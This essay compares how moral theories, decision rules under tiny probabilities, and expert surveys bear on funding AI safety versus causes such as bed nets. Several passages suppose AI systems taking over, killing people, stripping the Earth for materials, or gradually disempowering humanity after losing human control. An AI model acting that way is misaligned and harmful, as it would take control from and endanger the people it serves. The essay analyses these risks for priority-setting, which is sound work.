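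An equivalence theorist should therefore care a great deal about AI if it is likely to kill people, and much less if it isn't. The calculation is close to one that counts only people alive today, except that it also includes deaths in later generations. But even if falling birth rates eventually led to extinction, an equivalence theorist would have no reason to spend money on preventing that, whatever the forecast about AI.

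The philosopher David Benatar is the best-known pro-extinctionist. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Since every life contains some pain, he concludes that it is always better never to have been born. Mogensen thinks this argument fails for the same reason as the argument from the asymmetry to extinction, because something bad and something neutral need not add up to something bad.

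Other arguments for extinction appeal to the harm humans do to the rest of nature. Mogensen cites Paul Taylor, who thought other living things would most likely greet our end with a hearty "Good riddance!", and Todd May, who takes the case for extinction seriously because of the suffering we cause to animals. These arguments don't have Benatar's logical problem, but they depend on forecasts. If AI helped produce cheap meat without animals, May's case would be weaker. If AI replaced humans and then stripped the Earth for materials, our extinction would not help other species.

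Benatar and most other pro-extinctionists oppose killing people to cause extinction. Benatar would even allow some births if they spared the last generations from misery. So a pro-extinctionist may still have strong reasons to prevent a lethal AI takeover, as well as a reason to want fewer births.

### What we owe to people in need

On some duty-based views, preventing extinction would do the most good, but that doesn't settle what we should do. **Contractualism**, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is the theory that an act is wrong if we could not justify it to each person it affects. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* explains it with one of Scanlon's examples. Jones, a technician, is receiving painful electric shocks during the World Cup final, and we can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes. This would annoy millions of viewers, but none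 of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his. Under contractualism we don't add the viewers' complaints together, so we should free him.

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives in expectation. But it would improve each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, so the patients have far stronger claims.

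Curran concludes that claims to long-term help are extremely weak, whether we assess them by each person's chance of benefiting or by what is at stake for whoever would actually die. The second method gives weight to the fact that the victims would lose everything, and it makes a difference when people's risks are independent. If each of 100 million people had a separate one in a million chance of dying, about 100 would die, and halving the risk would save about 50 of them. Those 50 would have very strong claims even though nobody could name them in advance. But this catastrophe would kill all 100 million or none, so research would only make it slightly less likely that there were any victims.

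Contractualists can allow some adding up of harms to different people. Many would save ten people from quadriplegia before saving one from death, because the harms are close enough to compare. But a one in two million chance of survival is probably too small to count against near-certain death.

Greaves and MacAskill reply to duty-based views that when the stakes are high enough, and no serious duty stands in the way, people ought to choose something close to the best option. This is persuasive if the objection is only that morality shouldn't demand too much. But Curran concludes in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. The reply doesn't answer Curran, because the stakes look so high only after adding up tiny benefits to enormous numbers of people.

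A contractualist donor should buy bed nets rather than fund AI safety under all four forecasts, because the people who need nets have much stronger individual claims. Suppose $4,000 buys nets for 1,600 people and saves one of them, so each person's chance of survival rises by one in 1,600. Suppose also that the risk of extinction from AI is 10 per cent and that $1 billion would cut it by a hundredth, to 9.9 per cent. Spending the $4,000 on AI safety would then improve everyone's chance of survival by one in 250 million. That would save 32 lives in expectation, but each person's claim would be more than 150,000 times weaker than that of someone who needs a net. Even if extinction were certain without further effort, each claim would still be about 15,000 times weaker.

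If 250,000 such donors pooled their money, they would have $1 billion and could improve everyone's chance of surviving AI by one in 1,000. Spending the same money on nets would reach many more people than one donor could, but it would still improve each recipient's chance of survival by only one in 1,600. Everyone on Earth would then have a stronger claim to AI safety than anyone has to a net, so together the donors should fund AI safety, although each donor acting alone should not. If the AI risk were only 0.01 per cent, the pooled money would improve each person's chance by one in a million, and the donors should fund nets instead.

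The forecast therefore matters to governments and large foundations but not to small donors. It seems odd that the right use of the same money should depend on whether people decide together or separately. This is a reason to doubt either the theory or the habit of judging each donation by itself.

Contractualism also doesn't specify how much anyone should give. Rethink Priorities argues only that, if we ought to do either, we should help the global poor before trying to reduce existential risk, other things being equal. It also concludes that contractualism doesn't require prioritizing claims based on past injustice or a special relationship with the donor over the needs of badly off strangers.

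Some duties of justice require a specific amount. If a country owed poorer ones $50 billion for damage it had caused, it would still owe that money whatever the forecasts about AI, but the debt wouldn't determine how to spend the rest of the budget. Other duties only limit what we may sacrifice. For instance, we may not rob the poor to pay for AI safety or neglect our children to campaign for it.

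Special obligations can also give people reason to prevent extinction. Parents have a duty to protect their children, and a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill those children is a serious threat. Parents may not be able to do anything useful about it, but the duty itself doesn't give present needs priority over future dangers.

### Humanity for its own sake

Some views also give survival special importance without relying on trillions of happy descendants. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler considers a doomsday scenario in which people live out their own lives but the world ends soon afterwards. Someone looking for a cure for cancer might then see little point in carrying on. We still find things worth doing even though we all know that we will die. Scheffler thinks the imminent end of humanity would threaten our ability to care about anything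 far more than the prospect of our own deaths does, and that in this sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

Johann Frick gives a different reason. As Fanciullo explains, Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, as wonders of nature and great works of art are, and that valuing such a thing properly includes being disposed to ensure that it survives. This would explain why many people want humanity to continue but don't want to make the population as large as possible, since valuing something in this way doesn't require wanting more of it.

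On Ord's idea of a partnership between generations, people also have a duty to the past. People alive today inherited languages, sciences and institutions from people they can't give anything back to, and they can honour the debt by passing these things on. Letting humanity end would also leave unfinished whatever earlier generations hoped later ones would complete.

None of these reasons requires a long future. On the total view, surviving the present danger is worth enormously less if another serious one is likely in the next century. But keeping humanity going for even two more centuries would preserve something irreplaceable, meet our obligations to the dead and give people now alive successors to work for.

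Mogensen doubts that valuing humanity in this way supports survival as strongly as Frick believes, because it is appropriate to conserve things that are good on the whole, and humans are capable of profound evil. He cites Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be "a special tragedy". He also points out that over the last 500 years, human activity has driven species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians extinct at least as fast as they died out in the five great mass extinctions. Anyone who wants to conserve valuable things should regret those losses too. This seems a better argument for protecting other species than for caring less about our own, though protecting them and protecting humanity would compete for the same budget.

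The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it. If so, our reasons for wanting humanity to continue are more like loyalty to a family than reasons everyone must share. Such loyalty can still justify spending money on humanity's survival, but it is harder to justify to a stranger dying of malaria why that spending should take priority.

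People who value human achievement might not want the longest possible future either. Mogensen argues that if the average level of excellence matters rather than the total, a long and comfortable decline could make human history worse. Some achievements, such as proving a theorem, may also be worth less the second time. Some people who hold these views fear a future close to the easy life that optimists expect from aligned AI.

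What counts as humanity also matters. *'Humanity'* notes that Frick leaves this open, and suggests that people often think of humanity as something like a corporate entity, separate from its members. Such an entity might survive through digital minds that continued human traditions. Mogensen thinks someone who wants to conserve what already exists would naturally exclude radically alien descendants. On that understanding, an AI takeover would be a terrible loss even if the AIs went on to flourish, whereas on the total view the long-run loss might be small.

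### Which priorities stay the same

The next table shows where an extra donation should probably go under each view. It is based on the assumptions that AI poses a high risk under every forecast except gradual change, and that money can reduce that risk at a reasonable cost.

| View | Two-outcome | Continuing-risk | Gradual-change | Mixed-survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only suffering counts | Quick relief of present suffering | Relief of present suffering | Relief of present suffering, especially of farmed animals | AI work aimed at the worst outcomes |
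| The asymmetry, in Thomas's version | AI safety, for people alive now | AI safety, for people alive now | Help for people alive now | Better lives in the long future |
| Extinction is bad only through deaths | AI safety | AI safety | Bed nets | AI safety, if a takeover would kill people |
| Contractualism, for a small donor | Bed nets | Bed nets | Bed nets | Bed nets |
| Humanity matters for its own sake | AI safety | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Preventing an AI takeover |

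Only the small contractualist donor gives to the same cause in every column. A rule that fixes everyone's shares in advance would also not depend on forecasts, but those shares would still need a justification. A debt of justice does not depend on forecasts, up to the amount owed.

On two of these views, priorities depend only partly on forecasts about AI. Someone who cares only about suffering gives low priority to preventing extinction under all four forecasts, but whether they should fund work on farmed animals or AI research depends on the forecast. Someone who values humanity for its own sake wants to prevent extinction under all four, and values each percentage point of reduced risk about equally whether the future is long or short. The forecast still determines which danger to work on and how much of the risk money can remove. It may also affect how much to give, because nobody has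 a clear way to weigh the survival of humanity against the life of a child.

The priorities implied by the asymmetry and equivalence views depend on forecasts about AI, though they may seem unaffected by a smaller or less happy future because neither view gives any weight to creating happy people. The asymmetry makes the welfare of future people matter a great deal if they are going to exist, and an equivalence theorist needs to know how many people AI is likely to kill. Milder suffering-focused views also depend on forecasts, since they can favour preventing extinction if the future will contain very little suffering and oppose it if it will contain a lot.

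A contractualist who favours buying nets whatever the forecast must accept forgoing more lives in expectation as the risk from AI rises. If that risk is 10 per cent, a donor who buys nets saves one life in expectation instead of 32. If extinction is otherwise certain, the donor saves one instead of 320. Someone who finds the first choice reasonable but the second absurd is already letting the forecast affect their judgment.

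## Whether a small chance of a vast future is enough to settle priorities

On nearly every moral view considered so far, priorities change when forecasts change. But someone who accepts the total view and maximises expected value can reply that forecasts hardly matter, because a vast and safe future would contain so many lives that even a tiny chance of it could outweigh everything else.

### A one in a million chance

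A sceptic might assume that AI has a 0.01 per cent chance of killing everyone this century, that $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk, and that every century has 10 billion lives and a 20 per cent total risk of extinction. On these assumptions, spending $100 on AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion and saves 0.005 lives in expectation, a fifth of what the same money would save if spent on bed nets.

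Now suppose the sceptic accepts a one in a million chance that, if humanity survives this century, it will settle the Solar System safely and 10²⁷ people will live. This adds 10²¹ expected lives to the value of survival, so the same $100 saves an expected 100 million lives. Bed nets would again be the better use of the money only if the sceptic put the chance of that future below about one in five quadrillion.

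In a reply to readers of his post on the time of perils, a short dangerous period followed by very low risk, Thorstad conceded that even a one in a million chance of such a period gives astronomical value to reducing existential risk, on many assumptions. But he thinks a series of doubts could gradually erase longtermists' advantage. Suppose someone believes that the best longtermist project is 10¹⁵ times as good as the best alternative. Giving the time of perils only a one in 100,000 chance leaves a factor of 10¹⁰. Doubts about the moral theory and about whether the future will be good might each reduce that by another factor of ten.

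In the example above, though, the sceptic has already cut the estimate by a factor of a million, and AI safety is still four billion times as good as bed nets. Ordinary doubts reduce that advantage slowly, since even a 90 per cent chance that an objection is completely right reduces it only tenfold. A one in a million chance of settling the whole Milky Way, with 10³⁶ lives, would increase it a billionfold. Thorstad's approach therefore works best against people who already refuse to count the largest futures.

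Thorstad also points out that safety might not be permanent. If risk fell to 0.01 per cent per century but returned to 20 per cent once every 100 centuries, humanity could expect to last about 480 centuries instead of 10,000. He thinks that, without superintelligent AI, this pattern is more plausible than permanent safety, because people will invent new dangerous technologies.

He also thinks that granting a one in a million chance is more than a modest concession, because few quantities in nature rise, soon fall to almost nothing and then stay there forever. He suggests that, without a positive argument, most people would give such a pattern less than a one in a million chance, or perhaps less than one in a billion.

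One reader thought even one in 100,000 was far too low and offered Thorstad a bet, at 2,000 to 1, that within ten years he would think the hypothesis more likely than not. Another objected that he might change his mind because of cultural pressure. Still, very low credences are hard to hold consistently. Anyone who sees a one in 1,000 chance that good evidence will persuade them that a claim is probably true should already give it at least a one in 2,000 chance. Thorstad leaves aside the arguments about aligned AI, but they seem enough to justify a credence above one in a million, even for someone who thinks they are mostly wrong.

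### Fanaticism and the alternatives

Many people will still feel that so small a chance shouldn't decide where all the money goes. Philosophers call the view that it should "fanaticism". *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can save one life for certain or pay for research into running human minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Success would allow infinitely many happy lives, but its probability might be one in 10¹⁰⁰. A fanatic would fund the research, even if the $2,000 could otherwise save a billion people. A fanatic would also fund it for a finite payoff, if the payoff were large enough.

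Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He distrusts the intuition against it, since people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

A story in Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) shows most clearly how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives him ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives him 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning it by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. The man makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, because his final ticket, for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, had less than a one in 10²¹ chance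 of working.

Someone who rejects the final ticket must think one of the trades was a mistake, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. The usual way to reject a trade is to put an upper limit on value, so that at some point a longer life adds almost nothing. But suppose 10¹⁰ happy years are close to the limit. Then a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails could be better than one that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and one more second of misery on tails.

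A limit on total value makes the value of an act depend on how much good exists elsewhere. Wilkinson argues that a donor might therefore need to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. A limit also doesn't rule out favoring long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit and further benefits hardly count, but they would count for much more if the past was terrible. It could then be better to help a few people only if the conspiracy is real than to help everyone only if it isn't.

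Fanaticism also has serious problems. Consider a gamble that gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a fanatic who maximises expected value prefers it to any prize it could yield, and after winning would always rather trade the prize for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some weak assumptions, fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. In that case, preventing extinction might not come first either, because a religion that promises eternal life, or Wilkinson's positronium research, could outrank it.

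The debate is unresolved. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that rejecting fanaticism in full generality requires giving up a plausible principle, such as that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) finds that the general principles behind two of the main arguments for fanaticism conflict with it, although restricted versions of those principles support it.

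### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The simplest version of this rule fails because any outcome can be divided into more specific ones. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different lives, each extremely unlikely. Treating each of their probabilities as zero would mean ignoring the entire 50 per cent chance.

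Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes, say the worst 0.001% and the best 0.001%, except to break ties. The repaired rule still gives odd results near the cut-off. A chance just below the cut-off of creating 10⁸⁰ lives ranks no higher than a chance just above it of creating one life. A 0.0011% chance of a sufficiently large prize also still ranks above any certain benefit, however great.

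Applied to existential risk, this rule makes the forecast decisive. If a vast future has a 10 per cent chance, it is not an extreme outcome, so a donation that raises its chance by one in ten trillion counts in full. The calculation would exclude that future if its chance were one in a million.

Someone might ignore any *difference* that their action is too unlikely to make. A small donation to AI safety would then be ignored under every forecast. But a million donors who each ignored their own contribution could together pass up a large reduction in risk. Wilkinson makes a related point in response to the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that people live only once and can't rely on luck averaging out over many gambles. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, whose gambles can average out even if one person's cannot.

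### If the probabilities are not tiny

These puzzles may not arise for someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent and thinks society could lower it by a percentage point. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that. One donor has only a tiny effect on the risk, but few people consider voting fanatical even though one voter also has only a tiny effect on an election.

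Bernard thinks it reasonable to give a low credence to the whole argument that aligned AI leads to a vast and safe future, and says that anyone relying on that argument alone must be comfortable basing decisions on chances below 1 per cent. A probability of half a per cent is small, but it is far larger than one in 10¹⁰⁰, and safety regulators act on probabilities much smaller than half a per cent.

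The charge of fanaticism is therefore strongest against the claim that forecasts don't matter. It has little force against someone who believes the two-outcome forecast, but it is a serious objection to someone who rejects that forecast and still allocates the whole budget based on a one in a million chance that it is right.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Expected value also leaves out caution. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, which allows people to care more about how badly things might go. For three outcomes with utilities *u₁* (the worst), *u₂* and *u₃* (the best), and probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃*, an option is worth

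*u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)*

An option's value starts at the value of its worst outcome. Each step up to a better outcome adds to that value, weighted by *R(p)*, where *p* is the chance of doing at least that well. If *R(x) = x*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *R(x) = xᵏ* with *k* above 1, good outcomes get less weight than their probability.

A birdwatcher might have to choose between two reserves. At the first, they are certain to see 49 new species. At the second, they have a 50 per cent chance of seeing 100 and otherwise see none. The expected number is higher at the second reserve, but if *k* is 1.5, the gamble is worth only 0.5¹·⁵ × 100, or about 35 species, and it makes sense to choose the first.

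Risk aversion of this kind doesn't prevent fanaticism, because a large enough prize can make up for any reduction in weight. If *k* is 2 and survival can only lead to good futures, the 100 million lives in the sceptic's example shrink to about 160, which is still far more than bed nets would save.

The possibility of terrible futures changes the result. Suppose survival brings a 70 per cent chance of a utopia worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance of a dystopia worth −100, while extinction is worth zero. Survival then has an expected value of 40, but with *k* at 2 its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so extinction is slightly better.

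Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) applies this to the longtermist case. In his model, one unit of value is a year of extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98% |
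| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 1 in 67 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Preventing extinction makes all three other futures more likely, in proportion to their probabilities. By expected value, lowering extinction risk by one in 100,000 is worth about a billion happy years. But for someone with a *k* of 1.5, the miserable future carries nearly five times the weight of the happy one, though it is 100 times less likely, so that person should prefer a charity that works towards a peaceful end for humanity. In the abstract of the published version, Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermism, not as an argument for hastening extinction.

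Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the starting probability of extinction, but depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If a happy future is still 100 times as likely as a miserable one and its probability is above about one in 10,000, someone with a *k* of 1.5 should want humanity to survive. On the two-outcome forecast, where the happy future might have a 50 per cent chance, that person should prefer survival by a wide margin. On a mixed-survival forecast that gives the happy future a 25 per cent chance and the miserable one 20 per cent, the same person should prefer extinction, even though survival still has positive expected value.

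Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't risk-averse themselves should choose cautiously on behalf of others. He imagines a mountain guide who can't consult the hikers on her rope and knows that a few of them would rather turn back. It seems wrong for her to lead the group onward. Since many people affected by the choice between survival and extinction will be risk-averse, perhaps everyone should choose as a risk-averse person would.

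Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent would explain this intuition more naturally, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. They also doubt that it can apply to future people, because our choices affect who will exist and how those people will feel about risk. Suppose a couple could have a cautious child now, with an uncertain life, or a bold child later, with a safe and satisfactory one. The cautious child's attitude to risk would favour waiting and the bold child's would favour having a child now, so the couple would go against the attitude of whichever child they had. Mogensen likewise argues, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, that nobody has found a way to combine people's attitudes to risk that respects them properly and still works when the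 population can vary.

Their most practical reply is that someone who fears a miserable future should try to prevent it directly, for instance by working against permanent dictatorship. However risk-averse someone is, shifting probability from misery to happiness is better than shifting the same amount from misery to extinction. And people are unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, so attempts to end humanity would probably involve war, disease or dangerous AI, any of which might leave survivors in a worse world. These are strong reasons not to promote extinction, but weaker reasons for a risk-averse donor to pay to prevent it. They suggest that such a donor should put the quality of the future first.

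### When nobody can estimate the effects

To apply any of the rules so far, people must be able to put at least rough probabilities on the long-run effects of their actions. **Cluelessness** is the inability to form even a rough estimate of those effects.

In 2016, Greaves distinguished two forms of cluelessness about long-run effects. Holding a door for a stranger might change when that person conceives a child, and so whether a future tyrant is born. But not holding the door is just as likely to have that effect, so the possibilities cancel out, which Greaves calls simple cluelessness. In cases of complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets, for example, affect population, economic growth, politics and the number of animals people eat, and each of these could make the long-run future better or worse.

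This makes the comparison at the start of this section less secure. The figure of 0.025 lives for bed nets leaves out their long-run effects. If $100 spent on nets also reduced the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion, perhaps by making a poor country more stable, it would affect the vast future as much as the same sum spent on AI safety. A tiny chance of an enormous benefit is therefore a reason to favour one cause only if there is reason to think the other causes lack a similar chance.

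One hopeful thought is that most effects fade, so donors can ignore what they cannot foresee. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, models this. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of putting the world in a better state, worth *v* more each year, and *r* is the annual chance that some later event wipes out the difference. If *v* stays constant, the expected gain is

*p × v/r*

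If *r* is 1 per cent, a benefit lasts 100 years on average. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might when settlers spread through space, the gain is proportional to 1/*r*⁴, so dividing *r* by ten multiplies the gain by 10,000. Thornley explains that Tarsney deliberately chooses assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, including those about the speed of space travel and the difficulty of reducing risk.

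Uncertainty about *r* strengthens the case for longtermism. Suppose we are 99.9 per cent sure that *r* is 1 per cent a year, but leave a 0.1 per cent chance that it is one in a million. The expected duration of a benefit is then about 1,100 years, and 1,000 of those come from the unlikely case. Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well for people who simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, its advantage depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, so the forecast still matters to people who worry about fanaticism.

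The model measures how long a difference lasts and assumes the difference is for the better. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) starts from a deeper uncertainty, where the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Under one permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every set of probabilities in the range. Suppose a donation to AI safety is worth anywhere from −5 to 50, depending on which probabilities we use, and a donation to bed nets is worth 1. Neither is better on every set, so either is acceptable. Mogensen argues that this undermines many of effective altruism's usual rankings.

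Possibilities that nobody has thought of make the calculation even harder. In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays on unawareness that people trying to do the most good impartially can't list the main consequences of their actions, let alone give them probabilities. A forecaster in 1900 could hardly have estimated the risk from AI, and something equally unfamiliar may dominate the next thousand years. Adding an "other" category to the calculation doesn't solve this, because nobody knows whether its average value is positive or negative.

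Preventing extinction may be a partial exception, because its main effect is easier to predict than that of most reforms. An extinct species doesn't recover, so the difference between survival and extinction should fade slowly. In the Forum discussion *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, one participant thought Tarsney's model therefore favoured preventing extinction over preventing the lock-in of bad values or governments. Another replied that lock-in is stable and persistent by definition.

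We can know that an effect will last without knowing whether it will be good. That depends on how animals are treated, what would replace humanity, and how likely terrible futures are. We are less clueless about whether humans will exist than about whether their existence will be good overall. We may also be uncertain about how to reduce the risk, since safety research can help companies release more powerful systems sooner. Views on which only people alive today matter avoid much of this difficulty, because they don't require an estimate for the distant future.

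### What the forecast changes under each rule

The sceptic's $100 lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion. The table shows how many lives, or the equivalent, it saves as the chance that survival leads to 10²⁷ further lives falls from 50 per cent to one in a million. The same $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives in the near term.

| Rule | Vast future has a 50% chance | Vast future has a one in a million chance |
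|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50 trillion | 100 million |
| Expected value, with future lives counting only up to 10¹⁴ | 5 | 0.005 |
| Ignoring the best and worst one in 100,000 | About 50 trillion | 0.005 |
| Risk-weighted, *k* = 2, only good futures | 40 trillion | 160 |
| Risk-weighted, *k* = 2, some terrible futures | Depends on how likely they are | Depends on how likely they are |
| A wide range of probabilities | No ranking if survival might be bad | No ranking if survival might be bad |

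AI safety stays first in both columns only under unlimited expected value or under risk-weighting without terrible futures. A cap on value or a cut-off for small probabilities makes the priority depend on the forecast. If the probabilities span a wide range, a new forecast matters only if it narrows that range enough to show whether survival is good.

Forecasts would still matter even if the future had unlimited expected value. A vast future could make preventing extinction more important than distributing bed nets, but it would also raise the stakes of preventing dictatorship, protecting digital minds and avoiding enormous suffering. Choosing among these goals requires a view about which dangers are likely and which of them money can reduce.

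A small chance of a vast future can still settle priorities for someone who is unsure which decision rule is right. Beckstead and Thomas point out that someone who handles uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility, and gives any credence to a fanatical theory, will act like a fanatic. To avoid this, a donor would have to limit how much influence any one theory can have, for example by giving each a share of the budget.

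## What the evidence says about extinction and a long, safe future

Someone choosing between causes under any rule that limits the influence of tiny probabilities has to know how likely extinction and a long, safe future are. Discussions of AI often merge four probabilities: the chance that AI able to do most human work arrives by a given date, the chance that it causes extinction, the chance that it causes a catastrophe that many people survive, and the chance that risk stays low afterwards if humanity survives. Researchers have surveyed experts about the first three, but the main surveys leave out the fourth.

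Suppose, using invented figures, that such AI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction if it arrives, and a 25 per cent chance of making the world permanently safe if humanity survives it. The probability of extinction from AI is then 8 per cent, and the probability of a long future that AI keeps safe is 18 per cent. The remaining 74 per cent covers futures that the two-outcome forecast leaves out.

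### When powerful AI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey round from April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

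The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 per cent chance of 2065 or earlier. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the overall chance is about 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065.

On average, the experts also gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be like that of electricity, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor make. They gave another 35 per cent chance to a bigger impact, like that of agriculture or even the rise of humans.

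The wording of a survey question can shift such dates by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers a further survey from 2024, sums up the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

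### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Grace and colleagues put three questions about extinction to different random groups. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because some people gave very high figures. Another group considered only cases in which humans lost control of AI. These are a subset of the cases the first group considered, so the estimates should have been no higher, but the median was 10 per cent. Differences of a few percentage points between surveys therefore mean little.

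Estimates depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

The researchers in the 2023 survey also divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, assuming that machines will one day do every task better than people. The median was 10 per cent for "extremely good" outcomes, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 5 per cent for "extremely bad" ones, such as extinction. A typical researcher so put most of the probability on something in between, which is very different from the two-outcome forecast. Still, 38 per cent of the researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance.

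The newest expert estimates are for a catastrophe rather than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a LEAP round from May and June 2026, in which panellists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put that chance at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimate was 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a catastrophe of that size from any cause.

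Combining the two figures would require a probability of rapid progress. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" description at the end of 2030, and their forecast was 23 per cent. The panel's initial report seemed to present this as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. But someone could expect 23 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" and still think that description almost certainly false. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report and its summary, *Introducing LEAP*.

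The next table compares these estimates with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Who | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
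| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow AI progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |

In the tournament, the median estimates for a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of people were 12 per cent among AI experts and about 2 per cent among superforecasters. The median estimates for extinction were between a sixth and a quarter of these. If the same ratios hold for LEAP, its experts' estimates imply an extinction risk of roughly 2 per cent with rapid progress and under half a per cent with slow progress. This conversion is crude because medians from different questions and different people may not be comparable.

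*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains why predicting extinction requires a separate argument. People live in many places and conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Permanent disempowerment could instead happen gradually, as people handed over decisions and lost the means of taking them back. A forecast that counts only deaths would miss that kind of existential catastrophe.

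### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on the first 38 questions to be resolved. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6 per cent.

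Later forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are among the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month.

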